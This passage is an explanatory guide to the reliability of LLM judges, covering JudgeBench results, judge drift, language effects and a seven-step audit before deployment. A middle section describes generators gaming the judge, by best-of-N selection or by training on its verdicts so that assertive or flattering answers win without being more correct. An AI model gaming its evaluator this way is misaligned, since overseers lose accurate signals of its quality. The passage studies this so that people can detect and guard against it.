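In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, and all five judges they tested on it did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 53.9%. The questions also changed, because each set kept only questions that the model writing its answers sometimes got wrong, so the drop isn't due to the writing alone.

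Judges also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on one generation of models' answers. Most had trouble with answers from newer models but did relatively well on answers from older ones. All were somewhat worse on questions not in their training data. A judge trained on marked answers may therefore need retraining as well as new references.

A judge can do worse in another language even when the references are in that language too. ChatGLM-2's Chinese answers and OpenChat-3.5's English ones were right about equally often (50% and 45%), but Phi-2 and GPT-3.5, as judges, both scored four points lower on the Chinese answers. Phi-2 also did badly on Japanese. The references were in the same language as the targets, so these results don't show what happens when a Chinese target is ranked against English references. A mismatch in language or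 subject would probably add to the problem if the judge tends to score one language or subject higher than another.

The win rate of new targets against the references can reveal a problem before anyone marks more answers. References compared with each other win half their comparisons on average, counting a tie as half. If new targets that should resemble the references win 65% against them, something has changed. The generator may have become more accurate, or its mistakes may have become more convincing, and only marking some of the new targets can show which. If the method is 70% accurate on 100 newly marked answers, the margin of error is about nine points, so a fall of 15 points from an earlier large test would be a clear sign that the method has become less accurate. The remedy is a new reference set that matches the current targets.

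### Wrong answers persuade the judge

Some wrong answers rank above right ones because their work is competent except for a single mistake. In one JudgeBench pair, the task was to find the capacity of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The wrong answer used that limit as the signal's power and got 0.79 bits. The right answer subtracted the noise power first and got 0.5 bits. Both applied a standard formula and read equally well, so a judge could tell which was right only by working through the problem.

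Stronger generators make more mistakes of this kind, so judging helps them less. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out wrong answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.7%, because the judge could catch more of the smaller model's mistakes. With strong generators, and on very easy or very hard questions, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than the weaker judge Qwen2.5 7B did.

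Removing the explanations is one way to test whether they are persuading the judge. Ji and colleagues did this on 713 sets of eight answers in which the right ones were outnumbered. The judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68.4% of the time when it saw answers with explanations, and 65.4% when it saw only the answers. When the researchers attached each explanation to a different answer, the figure fell to 48.2%, so bad arguments can make the judge misrank answers it would have ranked correctly without them. If Meta Ranking did better without explanations in a similar test, that would mean the explanations were misleading the judge.

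The wrong references that win most often show what kind of mistake the judge misses. If they share a type of mistake, such as an arithmetic slip, a program can check for it directly. These references should stay in the set, because removing them would make it easier for later targets with the same fault to be judged correct.

The problem gets worse if the generator can adapt to the judge, which it can do without training by writing many answers and submitting the one the judge ranks highest. Suppose a rule accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the generator writes 20 independent wrong answers to a question, the chance that at least one would pass is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 5% bound fails because the judge selected the submitted answer but not the references. To restore the bound, the references have to be selected the same way, by generating 20 attempts at each reference question and marking only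 the one the judge ranks highest.

Training a generator on the judge's verdicts applies the same pressure across many questions. It rewards any change that wins comparisons, whether or not it makes the answers more correct. Tripathi and colleagues found that a more assertive or flattering style can be enough to win. Liu and colleagues used Meta Ranking to select training data but acknowledge that they did not study in depth how training affects the method. They tested the trained models on chat benchmarks, which don't measure whether the models' mistakes had become harder to catch.

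The sign of this failure is that the judge's acceptance rate rises faster than the share of answers people mark correct. In an invented example, if acceptance rises from 40% to 70% during training while the share people mark correct rises from 34% to 38%, most of the apparent improvement is false. Anyone training against a judge should regularly have people mark a sample of the new answers, and should keep a second judge that isn't used in training.

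### An audit to run before use

Ji and colleagues recommend testing a judge on answers from the generator and the kind of task it will be used for. One way is to mark 220 answers to different questions as right or wrong, use 20 as references (ten right and ten wrong), and hold out a random 200 for testing. Comparing each test answer with every reference in both orders takes 8,000 calls, and scoring all 220 answers separately takes another 220. A program can then try different sets of five references without more calls. With 200 test answers, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six points.

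1. **Compare with giving every answer the same verdict.** Call every answer wrong, or every answer right if the generator is usually right. If the judge is no more accurate than this, its verdicts are no use for accepting or rejecting answers. If its AUROC is clearly above 0.5, its ranking can still help a person decide which answers to check first.
2. **Compare with a threshold on absolute scores.** Choose the threshold on the same 20 references and look at the test answers where the two methods disagree. If there are 40 of these, one method has to be right on at least 27 for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. If neither method is clearly better, use absolute grading, which is cheaper.
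3. **Swap the order.** Take the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer and count how often the judge prefers a different answer after the swap. A judge that tosses a coin does so half the time, and one that always picks the first answer does so every time. A rate close to either figure means that the comparisons contain little information. A low rate shows only that the judge is consistent, and it may be consistently wrong.
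4. **Change the reference set.** Draw 100 sets of five from the 20 references, keeping the same mix of right and wrong. If many test answers pass with some sets and fail with others, the verdicts depend too much on the choice of references, and a larger set should help. If the verdicts are stable but often wrong, more references won't help, and the judge is the problem. Trying a set from another subject shows whether each subject needs its own.
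5. **Shuffle the test answers' marks.** Reassign them at random 1,000 times and score the same verdicts each time. For the judge in the earlier example of 100 answers, accuracy would fall from 0.70 to about 0.53 on average, and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.50. If the real result is no better than many of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the judge can tell right from wrong. If the shuffled averages are well above these values, the scoring program has an error.
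6. **Shuffle the references' marks.** Without ties, this can't change Meta Ranking's verdicts. If they also stay the same when there are ties, all that matters is how many references are marked right and how many wrong. With logistic regression, shuffling should remove most of the link between an answer's rating and its estimated probability of being correct. If it doesn't, look for an error in the program.
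7. **Report the results by difficulty.** Have the generator answer each test question several times, and divide the questions into four groups by how often it is right. If pairwise accuracy is high overall but close to 50% within each group, the judge is recognising easy questions rather than right answers. If it is below 50% in the hardest group, the judge's verdicts there are misleading and a person should handle those questions. Each group has only about 50 answers, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

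Anyone who uses these results to choose a judge, a prompt or a reference set should test the final choice on newly marked answers. The option that scores best on the 200 test answers has usually been a little lucky, so that score is probably too high.
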